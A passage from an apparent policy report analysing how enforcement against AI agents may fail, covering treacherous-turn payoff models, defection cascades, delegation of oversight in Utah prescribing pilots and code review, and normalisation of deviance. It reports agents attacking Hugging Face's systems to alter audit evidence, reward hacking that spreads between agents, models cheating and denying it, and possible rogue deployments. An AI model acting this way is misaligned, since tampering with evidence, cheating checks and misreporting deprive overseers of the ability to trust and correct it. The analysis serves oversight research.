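A chance of failure changes the result considerably. Suppose confrontation carries no direct penalty, but an agent that fails gets no further reward. The patient agent above would then need a success chance of at least 50.25 / 99, or about 51%, for confrontation to have the higher expected reward. An agent with a 10% chance would comply. Saklakov concludes that, without strong alignment or institutional safeguards, a sufficiently capable and far-sighted AI will default to confrontation, but that conclusion depends heavily on the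 assumption of certain success.

The same calculation shows that harsh oversight can weaken deterrence if it often shuts down innocent agents, even if it also catches every guilty one. In the model, the shutdown risk falls on agents that comply. If that risk rises from 1% to 10% per period, compliance is worth only about 9.2, and the agent needs a success chance of just over 9% to justify attacking. The agent with a 10% chance would now attack. Shutting down only violators would instead make compliance more attractive by comparison.

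Saklakov also concludes that people do best to shut an agent down first if they know it would lose nothing by confronting them. Peace is stable only if the agent would be worse off fighting. But this result assumes that each side knows the other's incentives, and an agent preparing a treacherous turn would hide its own. For several AIs, Saklakov only conjectures that one with an incentive to seize power could destabilise relations among all of them.

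### How one defection could start others

An agent's chances of defecting successfully may depend on how many others defect. Enforcers who can stop one agent may be unable to stop a thousand at once, so an agent that won't defect first might still join in once others have.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled decisions of this kind in 1978, using riots as an example. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still start, but nobody would join, so the riot would end with one rioter.

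The two crowds' average thresholds differ by only 0.01. An observer who measured people's average willingness to riot could not tell which crowd would erupt. A regulator who tested a sample of agents and reported their average willingness to break a rule would face the same problem.

Copies of one AI model may be less varied than a human crowd. If 99 copies all had a threshold of 1, a single rogue agent from elsewhere would lead them all to defect in the next step. If their threshold were 2, none of them would follow it. In a varied population, enforcers might still have time to react when 20 or 30 agents had defected, but a uniform population could skip that stage.

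The economist Timur Kuran explained why revolts with this structure take people by surprise. People who dislike a government hide their views while dissent is dangerous, so neither the government nor its opponents know how many would join a protest. A minor event can reveal a few dissenters, making dissent safer for others. Kuran used this to explain the East European revolutions of 1989, which few people foresaw, although many later thought they had been inevitable.

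AI training could produce similar concealment, because it penalises agents for showing a willingness to break rules, whether or not it removes the underlying goal. But a developer can copy an agent and place the copies in a thousand staged uprisings, which a government could not do with a citizen. Hidden preferences are therefore easier to discover in AI agents than in people, as long as the agents cannot tell a staged uprising from a real one.

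### A model tested on a real attack

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation joined an attack on Hugging Face's systems. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) models their decision to join as a mean field game, in which each member of a large population responds to the state of the whole group instead of to particular individuals.

The agents in the model have the right answers to their tasks but obtained them illegitimately, and they suspect that the grader will check how they got the answers. Each agent has a limited running time and chooses when to attack, if ever. An attack might let it alter the evidence, but it thinks it might also be caught and score nothing. It cannot call off an attack once it has begun. It attacks when no plan that begins with waiting would do better.

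Attacking is worthwhile at a given moment if

π(ψ + *c*) > (1 − π)η.

Here π is the agent's belief, as a probability, that the grader checks how it got the answer. The term ψ is the rate at which an attacker can fix its own record, and *c* reflects the benefit of a shared fix for the whole group, which grows with the number of agents present. The rate at which an attacker expects to be caught is η. If π is no higher than

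η / (η + ψ + *c*max),

where *c*max is the largest value that *c* can reach, the only equilibrium is that nobody attacks. An equilibrium here is a pattern of behaviour in which each agent's choice is its best response to what the group does. With η = 0.5, ψ = 1 and no weight on the shared benefit, the threshold is one-third. Nobody attacks at or below it, and every agent attacks at some point above it. If the shared benefit counts, there is a range of beliefs at which only some agents may attack. Raising η to 2 moves the one-third threshold to two-thirds. If attackers cannot alter the record at all, no belief short of certainty produces an attack, provided that attacking carries some risk.

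In the model, the more firmly agents believe in an audit, the more reason they have to attack, provided they can reach the evidence. A company that announces strict audits but keeps its logs where its agents can edit them might therefore provoke tampering.

Graber also finds that agents can join in large numbers without encouraging one another. In the basic model, over the range of beliefs where attacks occur, each extra attacker generally makes attacking less attractive to the rest. An extra attacker brings forward a shared fix that everyone can use, which gives each agent a reason to let others take the risk. This is the opposite of Granovetter's cascade, though the two can look the same from outside.

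The basic model did not fit the incident well. Its typical error in predicting the share of agents that had attacked was 0.054, compared with 0.043 for a simple S-shaped curve with no theory behind it. The error fell to about 0.02 when Graber let beliefs vary between agents and added the attackers' actual discoveries as public events. In that version, the agents respond to the same news with different beliefs and do not affect one another.

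Stopping the first few agents may end a mass defection if each agent joins because others have joined. But if the agents are all responding to the same discovery, stopping the first few changes little, and enforcers have to remove the opportunity that the discovery created.

Graber's model has substantial limits as a guide to future attacks. It can help explain how a population responds to an opportunity, but it cannot predict when one will arise, because it takes the times of the discoveries from the record. It also doesn't try to explain those discoveries, which a small group of coordinating agents and their assignees made. Nobody measured the agents' beliefs. The agents in the model never learn from seeing others attack unpunished, and they cannot stop attacking, although about 4% of the real attackers did stop.

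One extension, in which attackers' progress makes further attacks easier, had more than one equilibrium at about 9% of the settings Graber searched. At those settings, an attack already under way could continue at beliefs too low to have started it, so restoring the earlier conditions might not end it. This extension fitted the record barely better than the basic version, so the possibility remains theoretical.

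### Failing together without a plan

Agents can defect at the same time without agreeing to. Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes AI systems that have learned to seek influence and behave well because good behaviour earns it. Early failures are serious but recoverable. As people rely more on automation, a war or natural disaster might cause some systems to fail, leaving people less able to reward or punish the others. The others then have less reason to keep behaving well, and failures spread until people can no longer recover.

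Agents could also fail together without having hidden goals. A faulty update could cause every copy of a model to ignore the same spending limit on the same morning. In the first hours, this might look much like a revolt to enforcers. But engineers could probably reverse the update, whereas agents that had deliberately defected might resist correction.

The economics of AI make this kind of similarity likely. Training a leading model costs far more than running a copy, so most companies will rent or adapt an existing model instead of building their own. Companies that train their own have reason to copy a method that worked, since a failed training run is expensive. Developers also use current models to help build the next ones, which could pass on a flaw.

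Suppose that 100 agents each have a 1% chance of defecting on any given day, and that an enforcement team can handle five cases a day. If the agents act independently, more than five will defect on the same day about once in five years. If they are copies that respond identically to the same trigger, all 100 will defect on one day in a hundred, or three or four times a year. The average is one defection a day in both cases, so a regulator who tracked only the average would miss the difference.

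Agents built from the same model may still behave differently. Companies adapt models to different jobs with further training, which may change how the models respond to a chance to break the rules. Even perfect copies can be rivals if each one pursues profit for itself or its own principal. People are also built very alike and often fail to cooperate. But further training might direct a model towards a new job without changing a goal it already had, and copies that all pursued the same outcome in the world would have little reason to conflict. Researchers could test this by giving several adapted versions of one model the same opportunity to break a rule and measuring how often they break it together.

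### Objections to joint defection

Different goals make a deliberate conspiracy harder. A pricing agent and a scheduling agent may have little to offer each other, and either might gain by reporting the other. But agents with different goals can still share an interest in weak oversight. Larger conspiracies are harder to keep secret. If each of 100 conspirators has an independent 1% chance of revealing the plan, it has a 37% chance of staying secret. With 500 conspirators, that chance is below 1%. This calculation assumes the agents act independently, but copies of one model might all keep the secret or all reveal it. An informant built on a different model would therefore be more useful than another copy.

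Overconfident agents might spoil a treacherous turn by acting too early. An agent that believes it has a 60% chance of success when its real chance is 10% will make an attempt that probably fails, and overseers will learn from it. This is a serious objection to the idea that the first visible defection would also be the last. But premature attempts are still dangerous, because if ten agents each make an independent attempt with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%.

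If developers respond to a failed attempt by retraining only the agents they catch, the rest will tend to be those that judged their chances better or hid their goals more carefully. Their record will look clean partly because developers have already retrained the careless agents. Developers who instead treat one agent's attempt as evidence about every copy of the model can use the overconfident agents to find the patient ones.

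Overseers can also read conspirators' messages. Agents that agree on a plan through a company's own systems leave logs, and enforcers might stop them before they start. This objection is weak against correlated failure, however, because agents can respond to the same public event without communicating. In a threshold cascade, they only need to see that others have defected. Delaying that news might slow the cascade, but it would also delay the warning to other companies whose agents run on the same model.

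An agent weaker than the society around it may also have better options than defection. It could trade, persuade people or ask openly for some of what it wants. If these methods sometimes work, the agent gains more from complying and has less reason to risk a defection that would probably fail. This could prevent many early attempts, but would not by itself prevent a later one if the agent's chances of success kept improving.

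Waiting also makes less sense for small violations than for large ones. An agent that would gain from padding an invoice today has little reason to wait until it can overpower its overseers, unless being caught would ruin a larger plan. Frequent petty violations would therefore suggest that agents' goals conflict with the rules, but their absence could mean either that the agents are trustworthy or that they are holding back to protect a larger plan.

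## How delegation to AI agents could weaken enforcement

People could also weaken enforcement themselves by handing AI agents the work that lets people notice and correct violations. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that ordinary improvements in AI could lead people to lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, and that this loss could become permanent and even threaten human survival. Enforcement could fail long before that, so the mechanism they describe is relevant even to readers who reject their conclusion.

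Governments and companies mostly produce outcomes that people want, partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' dependence on people matters more, though it is less visible. Institutions cannot function without people's work, taxes and cooperation, so whoever runs them has to keep people reasonably content. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens' taxes less and answer to their citizens less. If AI replaced most human work, other states could come to resemble these oil states.

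Competition would drive the replacement of people by AI agents. A company that insists on strict human oversight pays more and decides more slowly than a rival that doesn't, so it may lose customers to that rival. States face similar pressure from other states. In this account, nobody has to seek power. Managers want lower costs, officials want shorter queues, and every agent may do what its principal asks.

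Enforcement depends on the people who work for the companies being regulated. A waste company that wants to dump chemicals at night needs drivers, and a driver can refuse, call an inspector or keep a copy of the instructions. If agents plan the routes and drive the lorries, the inspector loses those informants. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about the state, where police and officials can question or refuse orders.

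Developers could train agents to refuse illegal orders too, and such agents might be more dependable than a driver who fears for his job. But the inspector would then rely on the developer's choices about what agents refuse and whom they tell. Keeping human checks also wouldn't put a company at a disadvantage to its competitors if the law required every company to keep the same checks and someone enforced that law.

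### One task, handed over in stages

A hospital that pays its suppliers only after delivery might at first have a clerk compare each invoice with the order and the delivery note. The clerk can spot an invoice for goods that never arrived, and stays good at this through daily practice. Because the hospital has not yet paid, it has no money to recover.

The hospital then lets an agent prepare the payments, while the clerk approves each one and can still stop a false invoice before it is paid. After several hundred correct payments in a row, the clerk may start approving them without opening the delivery note. The clerk would then catch fewer false invoices, even though the written procedure hasn't changed. Going back to the old routine would take a few days, because the clerk still sees every case and remembers how to do the work.

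Next, the agent pays invoices immediately and the clerk reviews them afterwards. The clerk may find just as many false invoices, but the hospital now has to recover the money. Since payments no longer wait for the clerk, they can grow in number beyond what one person could approve in advance. Restoring prior approval would then mean hiring staff or delaying payments to suppliers who now expect them the same day.

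If a hospital clerk checks only one payment in 20 and recognises nine out of ten false invoices among those checked, each false invoice has a 4.5% chance of detection. An experienced clerk can check a sample well, but a new one would see too few invoices to learn the job. When the experienced clerk retires, the hospital may continue sampling payments without anyone who can reliably recognise the false ones.

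In the last stage, the clerk sees only the payments that the agent flags as unusual. If the agent accepts a false invoice, by mistake or deliberately, no person sees it. The clerk also forgets what ordinary invoices look like, which makes the unusual ones harder to judge. The hospital would have to rebuild a department to take the task back, and by then suppliers may be sending invoices that only software can read.

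Each step can be reasonable. If the agent makes fewer mistakes than the clerk did, the hospital pays fewer false invoices. Delegation can improve compliance while removing people's means of noticing a later decline.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

A programme in Utah includes several of these stages. Since 5 October 2026, the state has let Nolla Health's AI system issue first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne, choosing only from preapproved topical treatments. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case involving a side effect or an escalation.

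Accounts of the schedule differ slightly. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that physicians review cases daily in the second stage and check a sample weekly in the third. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, acknowledges in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that oversight becomes less rigorous after the second stage.

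The table below assumes that one prescription in 200 is wrong, each patient gets one prescription, errors are independent and physicians recognise every error they review. It also assumes that the second stage ends with the 500th patient, after which Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians check 100 of them at random.

| Stage | Prescriptions issued | Expected errors | Chance that physicians see at least one | Expected errors that reach patients |
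|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | 100 | 0.5 | 39% | 0 |
| Review afterwards | 400 | 2 | 87% | 2 |
| 10% sample, each month | 1,000 | 5 | 39% | 5 |

The first stage protects patients well but will probably reveal no errors. The second will probably reveal one, but by then the patient may have used the wrong cream for a week. In the third stage, physicians check as many prescriptions each month as they did in the whole first stage, so their chance of seeing an error is the same. But five errors a month now reach patients, and on average 4.5 of them are outside the sample that physicians check.

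The sample would be much more likely to reveal a sharp decline. If a software update raised the error rate to one in 20, a month's sample would contain at least one error more than 99% of the time. If the update only doubled the rate, to one in 100, the sample would contain at least one error in 63% of months.

Before each new stage, Nolla must show 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. An error rate of one in 200 would have little effect on the agreement figure, because physicians also disagree with the system when it has made no error. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier cases. At 96% agreement, 400 reviews would produce 16 disagreements, and someone would have to recognise the two real errors among them.

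The same difficulty arises in an older Utah pilot, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with the system's recommendations to renew 91% of the time. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. That is reassuring about its average quality, but it also means a rare, serious mistake could pass for a normal difference of opinion.

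Nolla's pilot is safer than it looks in the table because it has other safeguards. Fadul told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. At an error rate of one in 200, about 50 of these would have contained errors, enough to measure the rate well if the cases resembled real patients and someone checked them carefully. Patients also report their progress every week, and those who don't improve go to a clinician. But an unnecessary prescription could still go unnoticed if the acne clears up anyway.

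In another pilot, Utah requires more reviews before it loosens oversight. The company Legion uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians review the first 250 requests before renewal and the next 1,000 afterwards, and they must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first group and 99% of the second. If the AI made one error in every 200 requests, those 1,250 reviews would include about six errors.

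### A software company that doubled its output

Utah's pilot is too new to show how reviewers behave once an AI system produces more than they can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It covers 802 developers at a software company and 196,212 pull requests, or proposed code changes, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

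Because developers started using AI at different times, one study could compare each developer's output before and after they started, then subtract the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Its main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5. Total output per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, but part of that increase reached all developers at once, so the study cannot establish how much of it came from AI.

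Code review changed a great deal. The number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment. Reviewers had more to read, and approving without comment was the quickest way to get through it, so this could happen without anyone deciding that human review mattered less.

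The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. He and colleagues argue that reverts should have become more common if lenient review had let more faulty code through. They take the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that the revert rate does not capture defects, incidents or maintenance problems.

Their inference holds only if developers still notice faulty code after merging it as often as they used to. Suppose 10 of every 100 proposed changes are faulty. Reviewers stop five, and developers later notice and revert 40% of the rest, or two changes. Now suppose that busier reviewers stop only two, and busier developers later notice and revert only 25% of the remaining eight. That is also two reverts, but the number of faults left in the product has doubled from three to six. The same people often review changes and catch faults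 later, so both checks could easily weaken together.

Other figures in the study are inconclusive. At the level of AI use in April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. The new code may have had more bugs, or developers may finally have had time to fix old ones. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature, which favours the second explanation. The AI reviewers may also have caught much of what people missed. Researchers could test this directly by planting known faults in proposed changes and counting how many passed review.

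A steady revert rate is weak evidence that code quality hasn't fallen, and even weaker evidence that enforcement hasn't. Developers revert code that breaks something, but code that secretly collects more customer data than privacy law allows can run perfectly for years, so nobody has a technical reason to remove it. A reviewer who reads the change and asks what the data is for may be the only person who could find the violation.

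The company is only one case, and it adopted AI with unusual enthusiasm, but human attention to code has also declined elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed pull requests with traceable AI use less often than others, by a median of about eight percentage points. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level in pull requests with traceable AI use, and to 46% in the rest. The decline in the rest suggests that reviewers with too much AI-written code to read also read their colleagues' code less closely, although some of those pull requests may have involved AI use that left no trace.

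### Enforcers who depend on what they police

A regulator can detect a violation, prove who was responsible and still decide not to act, because acting would hurt the regulator. For example, a tax office might use one vendor's agents to process returns and discover that the vendor is breaking data-protection law. Suspending the vendor would stop refunds. Suppose the office assigns a benefit of 5 to ending the violation and a harm of 1 to each tenth of its processing capacity that it loses. If the agents handle 20% of returns, the harm from a suspension is 2 and the office goes ahead, but if they handle 60%, the harm is 6 and it holds back.

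The vendor can make the same calculation. Once its agents handle more than half the returns, it can expect to break the rule without being suspended, so until then it has a reason to take on more of the office's work.

A fine would disrupt the office less than a suspension, so dependence on the vendor does not rule out every sanction. But a vendor without competitors can recover the fine from the office by charging more when the contract comes up for renewal.

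States could also come to depend on AI agents for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues expect that if AI systems did much of the work, they would also generate much of the tax. Governments close factories despite the lost tax because no single factory supplies much of the budget. Stopping AI agents would be harder if a few AI companies supplied a large part of it, since any order to do so would also cut public spending.

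A regulator may also come to depend on AI to detect violations, for example if it is short of staff and buys AI monitors to watch AI agents. Kulveit and colleagues warn that human review of AI decisions in government may "depend on yet more AI-driven cognition". If the company that sells the monitors also sells the agents, the regulator would need that company's help to investigate it.

Utah is an example of how such a dependence might begin. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, told KSL that the state has long waiting times and a shortage of health workers. The Utah Department of Commerce says that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to behavioural healthcare. If an AI service came to treat a large share of them, suspending it would leave patients without prescriptions, and officials would get the blame. The pilots are still small enough that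 the state could end one with little disruption. But Boyd's office both promotes AI services and monitors them, partly through monthly reports that the companies write.

### Can people take the work back?

One reason delegation may not weaken enforcement is that governments can revoke it. Utah's contract with Nolla runs for twelve months. Stanford HAI's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* explains that, in Doctronic's case, the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct, but only while the company keeps to its contract. A government that sets an end date and conditions keeps more control than one that lets a practice spread without them.

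Using that control is harder when the people who can judge the system are not the ones who decide. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter objecting that the state had gone ahead with the Doctronic pilot without consulting the board (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They strongly recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The state's licensing division and AI office replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). The slides on the pilot's early data list changes such as outside validation of the company's figures and the removal of one drug. By October, according to Boyd, members of the board were helping to develop the Nolla pilot. The state could still draw on their expertise, but that might no longer be true after years in which few physicians had handled routine renewals.

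By He and colleagues' figures, to restore written human comments to 39% of pull requests at its new volume, the software company would need reviewers to comment on about 86% more pull requests than they do now. Otherwise it would have to produce less code, which its competitors might not do. Kulveit and colleagues add that people stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to replace it, so the supply of qualified reviewers could shrink before the AI system can operate without them.

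Another objection is that the principal remains liable, whether a person or an AI does the work. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla "fully responsible" for monitoring its system and forbids it to use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm. The state also can't waive federal law, as the law professor Sara Gerke pointed out to ASCO AI in Oncology. This liability gives a company a reason to keep monitoring its system even when no regulator does.

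The more often errors lead to claims, the more reason liability gives a company to keep human checks. Suppose a human review costs $10 and one case in 200 contains an error. The company then spends $2,000 on reviews for each error it catches. If 5% of uncaught errors would lead to a successful claim, the average claim has to exceed $40,000 before the reviews pay for themselves. Liability will therefore preserve human checks where errors cause serious and obvious harm, as in surgery, but will do much less to preserve them where each victim loses a little and may never find out.

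Well-aligned agents might also warn people that they were delegating too much, which would help a principal who had failed to notice. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can drift away from human interests even while each AI system does its job as specified. An agent that only processes invoices has little basis for judging whether a country's auditors are losing their skills. Even if it did warn the hospital's managers, they would still face the competition that led them to delegate.

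Aligned agents could strengthen enforcement by working as inspectors. An honest and competent AI reviewer could read every pull request, invoice or prescription, which no human staff could do, and detection might become better than it has ever been. Kulveit and colleagues give this possibility too little weight. But it is hard to establish that the reviewer is honest and competent, and to notice if an update changes that. Doing so takes people who can still judge a sample of its decisions for themselves, though far fewer than reviewing everything would take.

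Past automation did not end legal control, which is a good reason to doubt predictions that the next round will. Courts and regulators coped with calculators, autopilots and automated trading. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the work that required judgement, whereas AI may take over the judgement as well. They are describing what AI could eventually do across most of society. Nolla's system still resembles the older kind of automation, because it picks from a short list of creams and passes the harder cases to clinicians. The software company has moved further from that kind, because AI there both writes most of the code and reviews it, and late in the study the company began to approve some changes automatically.

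## How unpunished violations could weaken enforcement

Delegation leaves fewer people in a position to notice violations, but violations also go unpunished for other reasons. Each unpunished violation may make the next more likely, and how much it weakens later enforcement depends largely on why nobody punished it.

### Why violations go unpunished

Sometimes nobody who could punish a violation knows about it. According to *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026), Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident the company had not disclosed. A hidden violation can't change what other companies expect from regulators, but the company responsible and its agents may still learn that they got away with it.

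In other cases, people can see what happened but cannot hold anyone responsible. One entry in *Incident Investigations*, published by the research organisation Transluce, describes what may be agents searching five archives of historical newspapers through an outside service. Neither the model nor the operator is known. The searches look harmless, but a regulator who wanted to stop them wouldn't know whom to contact. Even a known operator may escape liability if it didn't intend the harm. Cornelißen (2026) argues in *Freilaufende KI-Agenten* that nobody is liable for ten cases in which agents attacked other people's systems without anyone intending it. Failures like these weaken later enforcement because anyone who wants to break a rule can see that an anonymous agent, or an unintended attack, is hard to punish.

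A third possibility is that no rule applies. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but the wiki hijacking fell below that threshold, according to *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026). A company that doesn't report such an incident breaks no reporting duty, so other companies don't learn from its silence that regulators tolerate violations. The harm comes later, if companies build products around a practice that no rule forbids, because the industry will then have good reason to resist a ban.

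Finally, an enforcer may have a rule, the evidence and a responsible party, and still choose not to act. A regulator that announces it will overlook late paperwork to pursue fraud may deter more fraud than before. But if it drops a fraud case without explanation, it weakens deterrence more than failing to detect the fraud would, because everyone can see that it could have punished the company and chose not to.

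Public records seldom show which of these reasons applies to an incident. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), existing reporting initiatives do not systematically record the information needed to identify an incident's causes.

### How companies learn that violations are cheap

A company can't observe the true probability of being sanctioned, so it has to estimate it, and unpunished violations lower the estimate. Suppose a company knows of ten past violations, two of which enforcers sanctioned, and takes that 20% as its own risk. With a penalty of 10 and a gain of 1, as in the earlier example, it complies as long as its estimate stays above 10%. If it then hears of ten more violations that nobody punished, the share falls to 2 in 20, which is the break-even point, and one more unpunished case makes violating look profitable. If enforcers sanction that next case instead,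 the share rises to 3 in 21, or about 14%, and the company would need to hear of ten more unpunished cases before violating looked profitable.

A company that always complies learns how likely punishment is only from what happens to others, so violations that stay hidden do not weaken its reasons to comply. Deterrence can therefore outlast the ability to enforce, at least among companies that have never broken the rule. A regulator may have to publicise its failures to get a bigger budget, but this also reveals them to every company it regulates.

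The mechanism is weaker where someone other than the regulator punishes violations. A hospital that learns of an agent's false billing may cancel the contract, and the vendor's competitors will notice that too.

### How training can reinforce undetected violations

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that pass a check and so makes similar attempts more likely. An agent can sometimes pass by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. If the check misses the cheating, training unintentionally reinforces it.

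Suppose an agent can solve a hard task honestly 30% of the time, while cheating passes the check 80% of the time and the developer detects it otherwise. A pass earns 1, an honest failure earns 0, and detected cheating costs *c*. Cheating then earns on average

0.8 − 0.2*c*,

which is more than the 0.3 from honest work unless *c* exceeds 2.5. A penalty below that level leaves cheating the better strategy.

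A high penalty has a different drawback. It may only change how the agent cheats. With *c* = 5, a crude method that the developer detects half the time earns −2, so training discourages it. A subtle method that the developer detects 5% of the time earns 0.7, still more than twice what honest work earns. If the agent finds the subtle method, training will reinforce it, and the developer will see less cheating than before.

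Imperfect checks are a realistic assumption. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that researchers usually detect reward hacking through human inspection or by having a language model judge the work, and that both can be unreliable. Asking the agent is not much more reliable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

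Cheating on a test breaks no law, so this mechanism matters for enforcement only if the habit spreads to other conduct. Anthropic published evidence in August 2026 that it can spread. Models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). It is still unclear whether this explains particular real-world incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR would study this by having outside researchers search a model's training data for similar behaviour, and perhaps remove parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changed.

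Agents can also pick up cheating from one another without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which could see their teammates' submissions. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Agents were also given a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

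Rejecting the cheat had only a limited effect. Most agents copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. The experiments changed only the label, so they don't show how agents would respond to a harsher sanction. But they suggest that an enforcer who catches one agent and leaves its work where others can read it may teach them to cheat the same way.

### How organisations come to accept anomalies

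Companies can also stop seeing violations as violations. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing seven people. From 1981, engineers found that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, although the design allowed for no such damage. Each time, the shuttle had returned safely, so they analysed the damage and judged it an acceptable risk. Worse damage on later flights then seemed only slightly beyond what they had already accepted. The night before the 1986 launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer warned that cold weather could stiffen the seals, but managers decided to go ahead.

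Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. By 1986, years of small decisions had changed what the organisation's rules allowed, so that flying with damaged seals was consistent with them. She rejected the usual explanation, that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies the idea to AI companies. It contrasts Vaughan's account with the "amoral calculator" model, which blames failures on bad actors who make bad calculations and which organisations find more comfortable. The expected-sanction formula assumes that companies weigh fines against profits. Doubling a fine may change the behaviour of a company that does so, but it will have little effect on one whose staff no longer think they are doing anything wrong.

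Suppose a bank's agent repeatedly opens customer files that it has no permission to read. An alert notifies the staff each time, and they could stop the agent. The first time, they investigate and find that it did nothing with the data. After the tenth time, they list the behaviour as a known quirk, and after the fiftieth, an engineer switches off the alert because it wastes staff time. If an update later causes the agent to send such files to an outside service, no alert will warn the bank.

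AISI had judged the risk of giving agents open internet access during tests to be acceptable for earlier models, and it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved, according to its *Incident Report*. This partly resembles what Vaughan described, because a reasonable decision stayed in force after the reasons for it no longer applied. However, AISI does not report that it had seen and excused earlier warnings.

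Vaughan's evidence is a detailed reconstruction of one disaster. Organisations also accept many anomalies that never cause harm, but few scholars study those in such detail. The Challenger case shows how normalisation can happen, but not how often an accepted anomaly leads to something worse.

### Can a rule lapse through disuse?

Some legal systems allow a law to lose its force if nobody has enforced it for long enough, a doctrine known as desuetude. Scottish courts can treat an act of the pre-1707 Scottish Parliament as lapsed after long disuse and contrary practice. English courts and most American courts reject the doctrine. West Virginia's highest court accepted it in 1992, but only if the law bans conduct that is not wrong in itself, people have violated it openly and widely for a long time, and the authorities have followed a conspicuous policy of not enforcing it.

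Under those conditions, only an enforcer's visible choice not to act can end a rule, so hidden violations cannot do so, however many there are. Formal desuetude is also a remote prospect for AI laws because they are very new. California's SB 53, for example, took effect at the start of 2026.

A weaker form could appear much sooner. If a regulator has brought no cases for years, the first company it charges may argue that it had no fair warning, or that the regulator has singled it out. A judge who agrees may reduce the fine without questioning the statute. Other companies would then expect a smaller penalty, and the regulator would have less reason to bring the next case.

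### What the 2026 figures measure

Several organisations have counted violations by AI agents, but most of these violations went against what users or testers intended rather than breaking laws. The counts are relevant to enforcement mainly as evidence of what agents do when nobody stops them.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have made such deployments very hard to shut down.

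METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, collected for the assessment, in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and participating companies shared only two in confidence. Of the public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which describe a model's testing and behaviour. Nearly half of the list therefore comes from one company's publications, which may reflect how much Anthropic discloses more than how badly its models behave.

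The list cannot be used to estimate how often violations occur, because METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and picked those that seemed most interesting. METR also cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. The companies could leave the project silently, and METR writes that its need for good relations with them affected some of its judgement calls. But METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which makes the included cases harder to dismiss.

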